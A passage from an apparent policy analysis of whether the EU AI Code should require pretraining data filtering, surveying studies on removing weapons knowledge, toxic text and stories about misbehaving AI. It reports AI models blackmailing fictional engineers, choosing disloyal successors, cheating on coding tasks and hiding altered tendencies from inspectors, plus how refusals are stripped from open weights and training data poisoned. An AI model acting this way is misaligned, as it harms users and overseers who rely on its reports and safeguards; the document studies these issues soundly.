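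The researchers argue that such an attack adds little danger, since someone who can find the right paper for the model can also read it. This is reasonable for a small model answering a question about one abstract, but less convincing for a model that can find fifty papers, reconcile them and explain to a beginner which steps usually go wrong.

O'Brien and colleagues also tried mixing false biology into the training data, hoping that a misinformed model would be harder to correct than an ignorant one. It didn't clearly help, and the filtered models often scored higher on the biothreat questions afterwards. The false documents may have made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess well.

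### Evidence from Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic ran a similar experiment in 2025. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, removed documents on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and then trained models from scratch. Accuracy on questions about these subjects fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, with guessing at 25%. They describe this as a 33% reduction, measured against the lead over guessing:

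(33.7 − 30.8) ÷ (33.7 − 25) ≈ 33%

The drop is larger than the margin of error, but it is less than three percentage points, and the unfiltered model's score was fairly close to what guessing would produce. Performance on general knowledge, prose and code did not decline significantly, while the results for mathematics were noisy. Chen and colleagues didn't test whether fine-tuning restores the knowledge. They describe the model's size only as medium and don't say how much of the data they removed.

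The most useful part of the paper is its comparison of six classifiers. The best on artificial test documents was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a large model given a written description of harmful content. It was too expensive to run on the whole dataset, so the paper tests it as a second check on documents that a cheaper classifier had flagged. This two-step filter worked less well than the cheaper classifier alone, and the model trained with it scored slightly higher on the weapons questions than one trained without any filter.

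A filter's high score on labelled documents doesn't guarantee that the model will learn less dangerous knowledge. The AI Office should consider this when a provider reports its filter's accuracy, and the provider should test the trained model too.

OpenAI has published a less controlled comparison for a much larger model. Before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI filtered hazardous biology out of the training data and roughly halved several biology-related datasets. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a model of similar general ability for which OpenAI had not halved those datasets. After they trained both models not to refuse, gpt-oss was about as good at biology as its general ability would predict.

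This result is discouraging, but it is mainly evidence about halving the number of relevant documents. If a fact appears in hundreds of documents, a model will probably still learn it from half of them. The two models may also have differed in ways other than their data, whereas O'Brien and colleagues changed only the data.

### Filtering single tokens

Removing whole documents is imprecise, because a long news article may contain only one dangerous paragraph, and the developer must either discard the article or keep the paragraph. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filter individual tokens instead. They note that GPT-2, an early language model, learned some French from short quotations in English documents, which suggests that models can learn from small fragments.

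The models had between 61 million and 1.8 billion parameters, too few to show dangerous abilities, so the researchers used medical knowledge as a stand-in. They wanted the models to lose this knowledge but keep their knowledge of biology. In one version of the filtering, the model could read the medical tokens but didn't learn to predict them. In another, a blank placeholder replaced them.

The second version worked best. The largest model trained this way predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the compute. For document filtering, the figure was about 1/30. These ratios make the differences in prediction look larger than they are, because each further improvement takes much more compute than the last. But the model scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions, while it did only slightly worse in biology and showed no noticeable loss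 in other subjects.

Rathi and Radford then fine-tuned the filtered models on medical papers until they matched the unfiltered model. They did the same to a model that had undergone unlearning after pre-training. At the largest size, undoing token filtering took 13 times as many tokens as undoing unlearning, but undoing document filtering took only 1.5 times as many. Document filtering had a much larger advantage over post-training safeguards in *Deep Ignorance*. The size of the advantage matters for the legal argument because the Code allows developers to use any method that works equally well.

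Rathi and Radford also tested whether a model can learn to refuse questions on a subject it knows nothing about. After the same refusal training, the model with blanked-out tokens refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model. The model trained on filtered documents refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

Token filtering still depends on good labels. The best classifier disagreed with the reference labels on about 11% of tokens. In a separate test, adding a few more errors made filtering considerably less effective. Developers can compensate by removing more text, but this makes the model worse at other tasks.

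### Suppressing knowledge during pre-training

Discarding the dangerous documents a filter finds wastes information that could be used in training. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) removed the most medical 20% of the data and trained a model on the rest. After every 50 normal steps, they added one step that made the model worse at predicting some of the removed documents.

In a model with about a billion parameters, it then took 2.09 million tokens of fine-tuning before the model predicted medical papers as well as the unfiltered one, compared with 0.10 million with filtering alone. The advantage grew from a factor of three in the smallest model to a factor of 20 in the largest, and general text prediction hardly worsened.

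The factor of 20 is impressive, but 2.09 million tokens is so little data that one modern AI chip could fine-tune a model of this size on it in under a minute. Fine-tuning on medical papers probably teaches the model how such papers are written before it teaches much medicine, so this measure may make recovery look easier than it is. When Glarou and Jaggi continued fine-tuning well past 2.09 million tokens, the suppressed model still did worse on medical questions than the model trained on filtered documents, though by the end it did as well as one trained on filtered tokens.

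In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) keep the dangerous material in the training data but try to confine what the model learns from it to one part of the model. They add small modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a specialised programming language. When the model trains on virology papers, the virology module always learns from them, while the rest of the model learns from them only some of the time. The developer can later delete the module.

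Deleting a module gave results close to those of filtering in models with up to 5 billion parameters. The reduced model also resisted fine-tuning meant to restore the knowledge about as well as a filtered one. However, this test used only about 0.5 million tokens, and Roland and colleagues expect larger attacks to recover some of the knowledge. With this method, one training run can replace several, since a company could publish the weights without the virology module and give vetted laboratories access to the full model.

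If this works at much larger scale, it will weaken the argument that some developers must filter. But they would still have to find the dangerous documents to send them to the right module, so they would still have to do most of the work of building a filter.

### Models trained on DNA and proteins

Some models learn from biological sequences instead of ordinary text. They predict the letters of a DNA sequence or the amino acids in a protein, and researchers use them to study mutations and design new proteins. Developers often publish the weights. Filtering the training data is already common in this field, but its effects have proved fairly easy to undo.

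In *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, Wei, Che and colleagues (2025) introduced BioRiskEval, a set of tests, and applied it to Evo 2, a DNA model with 7 billion parameters. Evo 2's developers had excluded viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals and plants, from its training data. Wei and colleagues fine-tuned the model on some of these viruses and tested it on a related species they had held back. After 0.72 hours of fine-tuning on one H100, a common AI chip, the model predicted the held-back species' DNA about as well as it predicted harmless DNA of a kind it had trained on.

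Recovery was much harder across larger evolutionary distances. When the researchers held back a whole genus, the level above species, fine-tuning helped somewhat in one virus family and hardly at all in another.

Wei and colleagues also tested how well Evo 2 predicts the effects of mutations in human viruses. After 28.9 H100-hours of fine-tuning, the correlation with laboratory measurements rose from 0.034 to 0.164, approaching that of an unfiltered protein model. Even without fine-tuning, a simple statistical model using Evo 2's internal activations reached 0.159. So Evo 2 had learned something useful about viruses from other organisms' sequences, although its ordinary output didn't show it. The researchers stress that these correlations are modest and don't amount to a real-world threat.

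Their experiment could not include an unfiltered Evo 2 for comparison because none exists, so it is hard to tell how much the filter had removed or whether fine-tuning restored all of it. Maiwald and colleagues, several of whom work at the UK AI Security Institute, avoided this problem in October 2026 by training both filtered and unfiltered protein models. The models had between 8 million and 3 billion parameters, and each trained on about 315 billion tokens.

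Removing all viral proteins from the training data, and in one version similar non-viral ones, made the models worse at predicting viral proteins but had almost no effect on their predictions for other proteins. The gap between filtered and unfiltered models grew with model size. From the smallest model to the largest, the correlation for viral mutations rose by 0.196 without the filter but by only 0.071 with it.

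Fine-tuning on the missing proteins reversed this. For the largest model, complete recovery on the most demanding test took 12 to 20 H100-hours, at a cost of $47 to $79. Maiwald and colleagues conclude that filtering alone is not a robust safeguard for such models, and recommend considering controls on access to the models or to the sequence data.

### Why the results differ

O'Brien and colleagues call filtering tamper-resistant and Maiwald and colleagues call it not durable, although their attacks used about the same amount of compute. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned a model with 6.9 billion parameters on 305 million tokens, which takes about 1.3 × 10^19 FLOP by the usual rule of thumb. Maiwald and colleagues used between 1.4 and 2.4 × 10^19 FLOP to restore the largest protein model.

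| Experiment | Model | Outcome of fine-tuning | Computing cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| O'Brien and colleagues | Language, 6.9 billion parameters | Substantial resistance up to 305 million tokens | About $50 |
| Maiwald and colleagues | Protein, 3 billion | Full recovery of viral protein prediction | $47–79 |
| Wei and colleagues | DNA, 7 billion | Mutation prediction approaches an unfiltered protein model's | About $116 |
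| Glarou and Jaggi (filtering alone) | Language, 1 billion | Full recovery of medical text prediction | Less than 1 cent |

The first figure is Maiwald and colleagues' estimate, and the last two apply their price of $4 per H100-hour.

Much of the disagreement is about what counts as durable. Filtering does well in O'Brien and colleagues' comparison because the other safeguards fail sooner. Maiwald and colleagues consider whether an attacker can afford to defeat it, and almost anyone can afford the $80 required. Their test is more relevant to a regulator deciding whether a model is safe to publish.

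The models also differ. Viral sequences are in public databases in the form that a protein model needs, so Maiwald and colleagues could reasonably ignore the cost of collecting them. Practical knowledge about weapons, by contrast, is scattered and partly unwritten. Related viruses also resemble each other, so a model that learns some of them can often predict others. Learning one fact about laboratory technique probably helps less with an unrelated one.

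The measured resistance to fine-tuning also depends on the test. Document filtering withstood 305 million tokens of fine-tuning in one language-model experiment, but 0.10 million tokens undid it in another. The models differed in size, but the larger difference is probably that O'Brien and colleagues asked the model questions, while Glarou and Jaggi measured how well it predicted text. A claim that a filter withstands a certain amount of fine-tuning means little unless the developer also explains what counts as recovering the filtered knowledge.

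The biological models are relevant here only as evidence about filtering, because most of them are not general-purpose AI models under the Act. They do a narrow range of tasks, and the outputs listed in the Commission's criterion do not include biological sequences. The largest protein model also took about 5.7 × 10^21 FLOP to train, well below the threshold. Its provider would normally have no duties under Chapter V, however dangerous the viruses left out of its training data were.

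### How far the results apply to frontier models

These experiments are good evidence that filtering reduces a model's knowledge of the filtered subjects. When two models differ only in their training data and one does much worse on virology, the filter is almost certainly the reason. Comparisons of released products provide much weaker evidence.

The main weakness is the small scale of the experiments. The models in *Deep Ignorance* used 3.14 × 10^22 FLOP, which is below even the Commission's threshold for general-purpose models. The 400-billion-parameter example would use more than 1,000 times as much. Any conclusion about models covered by Article 55 is therefore an extrapolation.

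Encouragingly, the gap between filtered and unfiltered models grew with model size in the experiments with token filtering, modular models and protein models. Larger models gain more from dangerous material, so they lose more when a developer removes it.

It is much less clear whether larger models are harder to restore. Maiwald and colleagues found that recovery took more resources in larger models, but Rathi and Radford found that larger models needed less fine-tuning relative to their pre-training. In Glarou and Jaggi's experiment, the number of tokens needed to undo filtering fell slightly, from 0.13 million to 0.10 million, as the models grew ninefold.

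The encouraging trend could also reverse. Rathi and Radford warn that a sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples the filter misses, or from a handful that a user supplies. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers, adds that models may work out dangerous methods by combining harmless knowledge from different fields. The small models in these experiments could hardly have done that, so we can't use the results to estimate how likely it is.

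The tests also do not measure the abilities that matter most under the Code. They cover factual knowledge or text prediction, whereas a signatory has to judge whether its model could, for example, guide a novice through making a pathogen. A filtered model might fail the factual questions and still be good at finding mistakes in a laboratory procedure that the user provides. The attacks show only the minimum that a determined person could achieve, since a better method might work with less data.

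Overall, I would put more weight on the evidence that filtering makes a model ignorant than on the evidence that it stays that way.

Research still lacks an experiment in which a leading developer trains a large model both with and without the dangerous material, then tests it against a well-funded attack. This would not require two full training runs. Rathi and Radford suggest that a developer could train on filtered data first, then add the withheld material to make a version for trusted users only. Comparing the two versions would show what the filter removed, and the cost of the extra training would roughly indicate how much an attacker with the same data would have to spend.

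## Experiments on filtering out text that shapes behaviour

The Code's example of data filtering is removing unfaithful reasoning traces, which is meant to change how a model behaves. The biology experiments provide little evidence about whether this would work, because they measured models' knowledge rather than their behaviour.

### Knowledge and propensity

The European Commission's Code lists capabilities and propensities separately as sources of systemic risk. A capability is something a model can do, such as explain how to culture a pathogen. A propensity is a tendency to behave in a certain way, and the Code's examples include misalignment with human intent, lawlessness and "power-seeking". A model can have one without the other. A good chatbot can write a phishing email but rarely does, while a very weak model might threaten its users without being able to carry out the threats.

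Propensities matter most for the risk of losing control of a model, but in the Code's risk tiers they are only an optional addition to capabilities. A filter that improves only a model's behaviour may therefore leave it in the same tier.

If a filter removes every document containing a fact, the model usually can't state that fact. Removing examples of bad behaviour doesn't prevent the behaviour in the same way, because the model will still respond somehow to an insult or a request for malware, and its response will depend on everything else it has learned. Developers also want the model to recognise bad behaviour and avoid it, which may require examples.

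Tendencies are also harder to locate in the data. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers altered some post-training data to teach a model undesirable traits, then tested several ways to prevent the model from learning them. Removing individual tokens was less reliable than the other methods for broad, diffuse traits. Rathi and Radford had successfully used the same general technique to reduce a model's medical knowledge.

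### Removing toxic text

Developers have long filtered toxic text, such as slurs and threats, out of training data. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) reports that models trained on the filtered data produced less toxic text but became worse at recognising it. Filtering for quality made models both worse at recognising toxic text and more likely to produce it.

In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether training on toxic text could make a model easier to correct later. They trained versions of Olmo-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, on a fixed amount of clean web text plus text from 4chan, an online forum known for abusive posts, which made up 0% to 25% of the training data. They then tried several corrections: a prompt asking for respectful answers, supervised fine-tuning on example answers, preference training on pairs of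 better and worse answers, and steering, which shifts the model's internal activations away from toxicity as it generates text.

The table shows toxicity scores from 0 to 100 on one of their two tests, with lower scores being better.

| Correction | Clean data only | 10% 4chan text |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None (base model) | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Prompt | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 |
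| Preference training | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

The base model trained on 4chan was more toxic than the clean model, but after every correction it was less toxic than the clean model given the same correction. Li, Chen and colleagues suggest that a model trained on few toxic examples represents toxicity in a way that overlaps with unrelated concepts, so suppressing toxicity damages those concepts too, and that more examples make its concept of toxicity more distinct. Their finding that simple classifiers applied to the model's activations identified toxic text slightly more accurately after the model was trained on 4chan supports this explanation.

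The size of the benefit varies a lot. Supervised fine-tuning gained less than two points, which could easily be noise, while preference training gained eleven. Strong steering also made the 4chan model noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text, so its score of 2.6 overstates the benefit. Weak steering is the fairer comparison because it barely affected either model's predictions. Steering worked best with a 4chan share of about 10%, and adding more toxic text didn't help. The researchers warn that developers would have to find the right share for their own models. These results all come from small models trained on at most 26 billion tokens.

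The first row of the table matters for anyone who publishes a base model, because the benefit of toxic data appears only after someone corrects the model. People who download a base model may never correct it.

### Rewriting and labelling harmful text

A developer can also keep a harmful document's information but change how the document presents it. *Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) used classifiers to score web documents from 0 (safe) to 5, and a language model to rewrite the moderately harmful ones. For example, a web page showing a postcard of a lynching became a conversation in which a parent explains to a child what happened. The researchers turned the worst documents into dialogues in which an assistant refuses a harmful request, and then into short texts on why such requests are wrong.

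They trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on different versions of the data. They then instruction-tuned each model, which included refusal training, and afterwards fine-tuned it on school mathematics. The last column shows how often the finished model complied with harmful requests.

| Pre-training data | Harmful requests that succeeded |
| --- | --- |
| Unfiltered web text | 38.8% |
| Only the safest documents | 43.8% |
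| Safest documents and rewritten ones | 33.6% |
| The same, plus refusal dialogues | 25.1% |
| The same, plus moral education | 20.0% |

Filtering alone made the model less safe than no filtering. Maini and colleagues think that a model that has never seen unsafe text doesn't learn how to respond to it. Right after instruction tuning, all the models they compared refused nearly everything. The differences in pre-training showed only after fine-tuning on school mathematics had made the models refuse less. The effect of the pre-training data therefore survived post-training, but the usual safety tests would have missed it. However, this fine-tuning is a much gentler test than an attack designed to remove refusals.

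Adding a warning tag to harmful passages reduced the figure to about 8%. The method requires the software that generates text to drop continuations the model associates with the tag. It is of little use for open weights, since anyone with a copy can generate text without this step.

Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, used the same model size and much of the same data to study timing. They trained four base models on 600 billion tokens, adding the rewritten documents and refusals to the safe text from the start, after 20% of the tokens, after 60%, or never. With ordinary text generation, the model trained only on safe text was the least safe, and the models that started at 20% and 60% were the safest. The pattern was similar after instruction tuning. After fine-tuning on mathematics, starting at 20% worked best.

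This supports the earlier result, but it isn't an independent replication, because the two teams overlap heavily. The comparison also has no model trained on unfiltered text, so it shows that safe-only data is worse than rewritten data, but not that it is worse than unfiltered data. The only direct evidence for that is still the five-point rise in the table, which is a weak basis for a rule because it is small and comes from a 1.7-billion-parameter model.

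### Text about AI

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether training 6.9-billion-parameter models on text about badly behaved AI makes them behave badly. They removed most discussion of AI from one model's training data with a blocklist, which flagged 9.3% of the pre-training data. They trained two other models on the unfiltered data plus artificial documents, about 1% of the total, in which AIs in high-stakes situations behaved badly (for one model) or well (for the other). They then gave each base model thousands of scenarios with two options, such as whether to make a successor model loyal to its developers or to itself.

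| Training data | Bad option, scenarios related to the added documents | Bad option, other scenarios |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| AI discussion removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra documents on badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| Extra documents on well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

Filtering helped here, but adding good examples helped far more, and doing both worked about as well as adding the examples alone. Choosing at random would pick the good option 50% of the time, so the unfiltered model preferred it only weakly.

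The advantage of the good examples persisted after instruction tuning and preference training. When both were prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on good examples chose the bad option 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the unfiltered model. The model trained on extra stories about badly behaved AI also ended up better than the unfiltered one. Tice and colleagues suggest that exposure to bad behaviour may have made that behaviour easier to target in post-training, much as in the 4chan experiment.

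Developers can also add the good examples late. Adding them only in the last 1% of base-model training gave 15.2% after post-training, close to the 13.2% from adding them throughout. Scores on general benchmarks fell by two to four percentage points.

### How much survives in larger models

These results come from models far below the upper tier, with much lighter post-training than a leading company would use. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) describes a test on a model similar to o4-mini, one of the company's reasoning models. OpenAI trained one copy on about 340 million tokens of Tice and colleagues' stories about well-behaved AI, and a second on a similar amount about badly behaved AI. It then put both copies, and a third trained on neither set of stories, through reasoning training.

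On the original multiple-choice questions, the three models still ranked as expected, but the differences were smaller. In ordinary chat tests, models trained on either kind of story did as well as or better than the model trained on none, and on one benchmark the stories about badly behaved AI worked better. In agent tests, such as whether a model cheats on impossible coding tasks, the three did about equally well on average. OpenAI didn't test filtering, but if a model behaves no worse as an agent after training on hundreds of thousands of documents about badly behaved AI, removing such documents seems unlikely to improve it much.

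There is some evidence that post-training overrides more of what a model learned earlier when the model is larger. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) reports on models whose training data contained planted comments favouring one of two entities. Instruction tuning left about 40% of the resulting bias in a model with 65 million parameters, but under 15% in models with 709 million and 1.3 billion.

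Companies nevertheless use documents of this kind. Slashdot's *Anthropic Says 'Evil' Portrayals of AI Were Responsible For Claude's Blackmail Attempts* quotes Anthropic as saying it believes the blackmail came from internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation. Some earlier Claude models blackmailed fictional engineers in up to 96% of test runs, while models since Claude Haiku 4.5 have never done so in the tests. According to The Next Web (2026), Anthropic addressed the problem by writing new training data in which AI characters choose well and explain why. Tice and colleagues' results would support adding text like this to counter the bad examples.

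Successive Claude models differ in many ways, so the drop to zero is weak evidence about any one cause. Anthropic found that some training reduced measured misalignment without improving results on separate audits. But it reports that documents about its constitution (the principles it wants Claude to follow) and stories about admirable AIs improved behaviour in situations very unlike the training text.

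The largest controlled test is less encouraging. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) tested models with up to 110 billion parameters on an invented task of assigning ships to trade routes. They first trained the largest model on 190 million tokens of documents about dispatchers who follow a fair-trading charter even when it costs money. They then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which the ship that complied with the charter was also the most profitable choice. When the charter and profit later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time.

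Replacing 164 of those examples with ones that favoured profit reduced this to 13%. In conversation, the altered model still endorsed the charter about as often as before, so an inspector who only asked it about its principles would have missed the change.

The contrary examples amounted to fewer than 100,000 tokens, whereas the effect of the strongest biology filter withstood fine-tuning on 305 million. The two tests measure different things, but a tendency that a model learns from documents looks much easier to reverse than a gap in its knowledge. This kind of text also does not reliably prevent emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model misbehave generally. Tice and colleagues found that their good examples gave no protection, and *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) reports the same for artificial documents when the misbehaviour began with a model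 cheating to earn rewards in training.

### Why a blanket filtering rule could backfire

The Code requires "appropriate" safety measures, which its glossary defines as "suitable and necessary" for assessing or mitigating systemic risk. A filter that makes a model more likely to comply with harmful requests is not suitable, however much objectionable text it removes. A rule requiring every provider to delete toxic text and stories about dangerous AI would force some to use such a filter. It would also prevent them from rewriting the text instead, which worked better in the experiments.

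The evidence is too limited to say that this would happen in a model of the size Article 55 covers. But it does justify choosing measures separately for each model, since nobody can yet predict whether a given behavioural filter will help. Appendix 3.3 of the Code already requires signatories to test how well the safeguards they rely on work, so a developer that filters out toxic text should check whether its model has become worse at recognising such text.

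Such tests need to go beyond multiple-choice questions. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) describes a method for predicting which fine-tuning data will make a model misbehave. Filtering data with this method often improved multiple-choice results, but the benefit was unclear in tests of behaviour.

None of this weakens the case for filtering dangerous biology, since Rathi and Radford's token-filtered model could still learn to refuse medical questions. Any filtering requirement would have to specify whether it targets knowledge or behaviour, because a general order to remove "harmful content" would cover both. Some filters would fall in between, removing knowledge in order to protect a check on behaviour. For example, Tice and colleagues suggest that it may still be worth removing detailed discussions of how developers monitor a model's reasoning, since these could help the model work out when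 someone is watching.

The Code's example of unfaithful reasoning traces is also narrower than the filters in these experiments, because it would remove demonstrations of unfaithful reasoning but leave discussion of it in the data. That seems sensible, but none of these experiments tested it. A provider could also use reinforcement learning to improve the model's behaviour directly. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, report that rewarding good conduct in realistic scenarios improved behaviour well outside the training subjects, and that the gains persisted under adversarial pressure. If a signatory could show that this method worked at least as well as filtering, recital (f) would support choosing it.

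Under a flexible standard, any company that skipped filtering could easily claim that it kept the bad text on purpose. The AI Office should accept this excuse only from a developer that did something useful with the text and measured the result. The excuse is weakest for a company that publishes an unfiltered base model, because it has left whoever downloads the weights to correct the model.

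## What developers filter, and what happens to models after release

In the experiments described so far, researchers usually published what they had removed and what difference it made. Companies that release large models publish much less, so it is hard to tell how many of them filter out dangerous knowledge or how well their filters work.

### What OpenAI disclosed about gpt-oss

OpenAI released gpt-oss on 5 August 2025 in two sizes, under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes the safety filter in one sentence. OpenAI removed harmful content from the pre-training data, especially hazardous biosecurity knowledge, by reusing GPT-4o's filters for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear material. GPT-4o is a closed model, so OpenAI doesn't filter only the models whose weights it plans to publish. The model card doesn't describe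 how the filters work, or give the number of documents they removed or an estimate of how many they missed.

OpenAI's comparison of gpt-oss with o4-mini doesn't fill this gap, because it mainly concerned halving the biology datasets. Wallace and colleagues also interpret its result more hopefully, suggesting that an attacker might gain little from quickly training gpt-oss on more biology. That is plausible for general biology, but it has little bearing on the specific documents that the filter removed.

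OpenAI tested the finished model much more thoroughly. Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker with technical expertise and a computing budget of at least a million dollars. They trained gpt-oss to stop refusing unsafe prompts, which brought refusals close to zero without making the model worse at general science questions. They then trained it further on biology tasks, with access to a web browser.

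The resulting model did slightly better than OpenAI's o3 on one of four internal biology tests and worse on the others. It fell well short of human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss stayed below its "High" threshold, at which a model could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat.

This is more useful for the Code's purposes than a longer description of the filter. A signatory has to show that the risk is acceptable even if someone fine-tunes the model, and it doesn't matter whether the model falls short because of a filter or because it is too weak. But the same test can't show that the filter contributed anything.

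OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss also relied on a comparison with open-weight models already available, such as DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K2. On most of the biology tests, at least one of them scored close to gpt-oss. As mentioned earlier, the weakness of this reasoning is that developers can use each release to justify the next.

OpenAI probably had no duty under Article 55 to mitigate the risks of gpt-oss. Training the larger version took 2.1 million hours on H100 chips. Even if every chip had constantly run at its peak speed of about 10^15 operations per second for 16-bit arithmetic, which never happens in practice, the total would have been:

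2.1 million hours × 3,600 seconds × 10^15 FLOP per second ≈ 7.6 × 10^24 FLOP

This is below 10^25, although post-training and synthetic data could add to it. If the model is in the lower tier and its licence qualifies for the open-source exemption, as Apache 2.0 normally should, OpenAI didn't have to describe the filter to the AI Office. The clearest disclosure of a weapons filter by a leading company may therefore have been voluntary.

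### What other developers disclose

In late 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from AI, compared eight developers' safety frameworks with the Code. The table shows the safeguards the institute listed under Measure 5.1, alongside the Code's signatories as Soares reported them in July 2026.

| Developer | Safeguards in the comparison | Signed the Code? |
| --- | --- | --- |
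| Anthropic | Red-teaming, monitoring, rapid remediation, rules for trusted users | Yes |
| OpenAI | Refusal training, real-time classifiers, action against accounts | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | A process for developing and reviewing safeguards | Yes |
| Meta | Examples such as fine-tuning, misuse filtering and staged release | No |
| xAI | Safety training, system prompts, filters on inputs and outputs | Safety and security chapter only |
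| DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud | No public framework found | Not on Soares' list |

Amazon, Microsoft and Mistral AI have also signed, but the comparison doesn't cover them. Signatories must describe their safeguards to the AI Office for any upper-tier model, so the AI Office may know much more about these three companies' filtering than the public does.

No entry in the table mentions filtering the training data. (Meta's "misuse filtering" probably refers to requests and answers.) This is only weak evidence that these companies don't filter, because OpenAI had already filtered the data for gpt-oss and its entry doesn't mention that. Anthropic has published a controlled experiment on filtering out weapons knowledge, which shows that Anthropic can build such a filter. Publishing the experiment doesn't commit the company to using one for Claude.

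The Frontier Model Forum includes data filtering in a report on methods that its members are using or researching. Those members could include a company that filters the training data for every model and one that has only run a small study.

Developers disclose more about refusals than about filtering. For example, *Model Capability Assessment and Safeguards for Biological Weaponization* (2026) reports that Meta claimed a 98% refusal rate on bioweapons requests for its Muse Spark model in April 2026. Refusal rates don't measure how much dangerous biology a model learned, since a model could score 98% whether it learned a great deal or none.

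Developers also differ on whether to release base models. OpenAI released gpt-oss only as post-trained reasoning models, while Meta (Llama 3.1), Google (Gemma 3) and DeepSeek (V3) published the weights of both base and chat versions. Keeping the base model private offers little protection, since Wallace and colleagues removed nearly all of gpt-oss's refusals without it. But people who download a base model generally don't have to remove refusals at all, so what the model learned from its training data matters even more.

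### Apertus, a model built with the Act in mind

The Apertus models come from a Swiss public project led by researchers at the technical universities EPFL and ETH Zurich. Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025) write in *Apertus* that they designed their filtering to comply with the data provisions of the EU AI Act and similar regulations. They published base and instruction-tuned versions with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, along with the training code and data-preparation scripts.

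They applied three compliance filters to the web data:

- **Opt-outs.** They took the robots.txt files of up to two million of the largest web domains as of January 2025 and applied them retroactively to web crawls going back to 2013. If a site now blocked AI crawlers, they deleted its older pages too. This removed about 8% of the English tokens and 4% of those in other languages. If they couldn't obtain a site's file, they treated its pages as usable.
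- **Personal data.** They replaced email addresses, IP addresses and bank account numbers with markers, and kept the rest of each document.
- **Toxic text.** They trained classifiers for nine languages and removed the 5% of documents in each language with the highest toxicity scores.

None of these filters targets knowledge about weapons. The toxicity classifiers detect violence, abuse, and bias based on race, gender, religion or ability. A paper on how a virus spreads would probably pass. Hernández-Cano and colleagues also didn't run the toxicity filter on web pages that another classifier had selected for educational value, and those pages probably include many such papers.

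The project's advisers include a lawyer from Vischer, a Swiss law firm. The team set out to comply with the Act and had legal advice available, and it apparently didn't think it had to remove dangerous science from its training data. This reading of the Act has no legal authority, but it fits the text of Article 53.

The larger model's training compute puts it below the upper tier:

6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP

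This is 63% of the threshold, and the same model would have needed about 24 trillion tokens to reach it. Unless the Commission designates Apertus as having systemic risk, its developers have no duties under Article 55. The case therefore shows how a conscientious provider in the lower tier understands its duties, but it isn't a precedent for a leading developer.

Apertus's training data is unusually easy to check. Someone with enough computing power could rebuild most of it and search it with a keyword list like the one from *Deep Ignorance* to estimate how much hazardous biology the model was trained on. The Swiss team has also published its filters, which don't address weapons. Outsiders can't run the same check on gpt-oss because its training data is secret, and they can't inspect the weapons filter that OpenAI has described.

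### What people do with published weights

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can't take them back, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out. People have altered published models on a large scale. The creator of one tool for removing refusals told the Financial Times that people had used it to make more than 3,500 models, which had been downloaded 13 million times in total, according to The Irish Times' *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (2026). He also said he had removed the safeguards from Google's Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release.

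CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reported in October 2026 that Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, listed more than 8,000 under a common search term for models with their refusals removed. The count shows that such models are easy to get, but it doesn't measure how many people misuse them, because one person can download many models and plenty of users probably just want a model that will write violent fiction or stop lecturing them.

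In a 2026 study of how this affects biological risk, RAND, a US research institute, evaluated several open-weight models and tampered with them to remove their safeguards. Steph Guerra, who leads RAND's research on AI and biotechnology, said that the models' capabilities were quite comparable to those of frontier models, and that removing the safeguards was "pretty trivial and low-cost". She thought many capable actors could obtain a capable model without safeguards.

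Guerra was more cautious about what this means for an actual attack, because information is one small step in a long process. An attacker would still have to obtain materials, then make, test and release the agent. She also said it is really hard to test the risk from start to finish. RAND's result is therefore strong evidence against relying on refusal training for a published model, but much weaker evidence about how likely an attack has become.

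The Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test* warns that removing refusals can also make a model perform measurably worse, and that the outcome is uncertain for the largest models. But Wallace and colleagues avoided this loss of performance on gpt-oss with careful training. A well-funded attacker would therefore probably avoid the damage that a casual user might do to a model.

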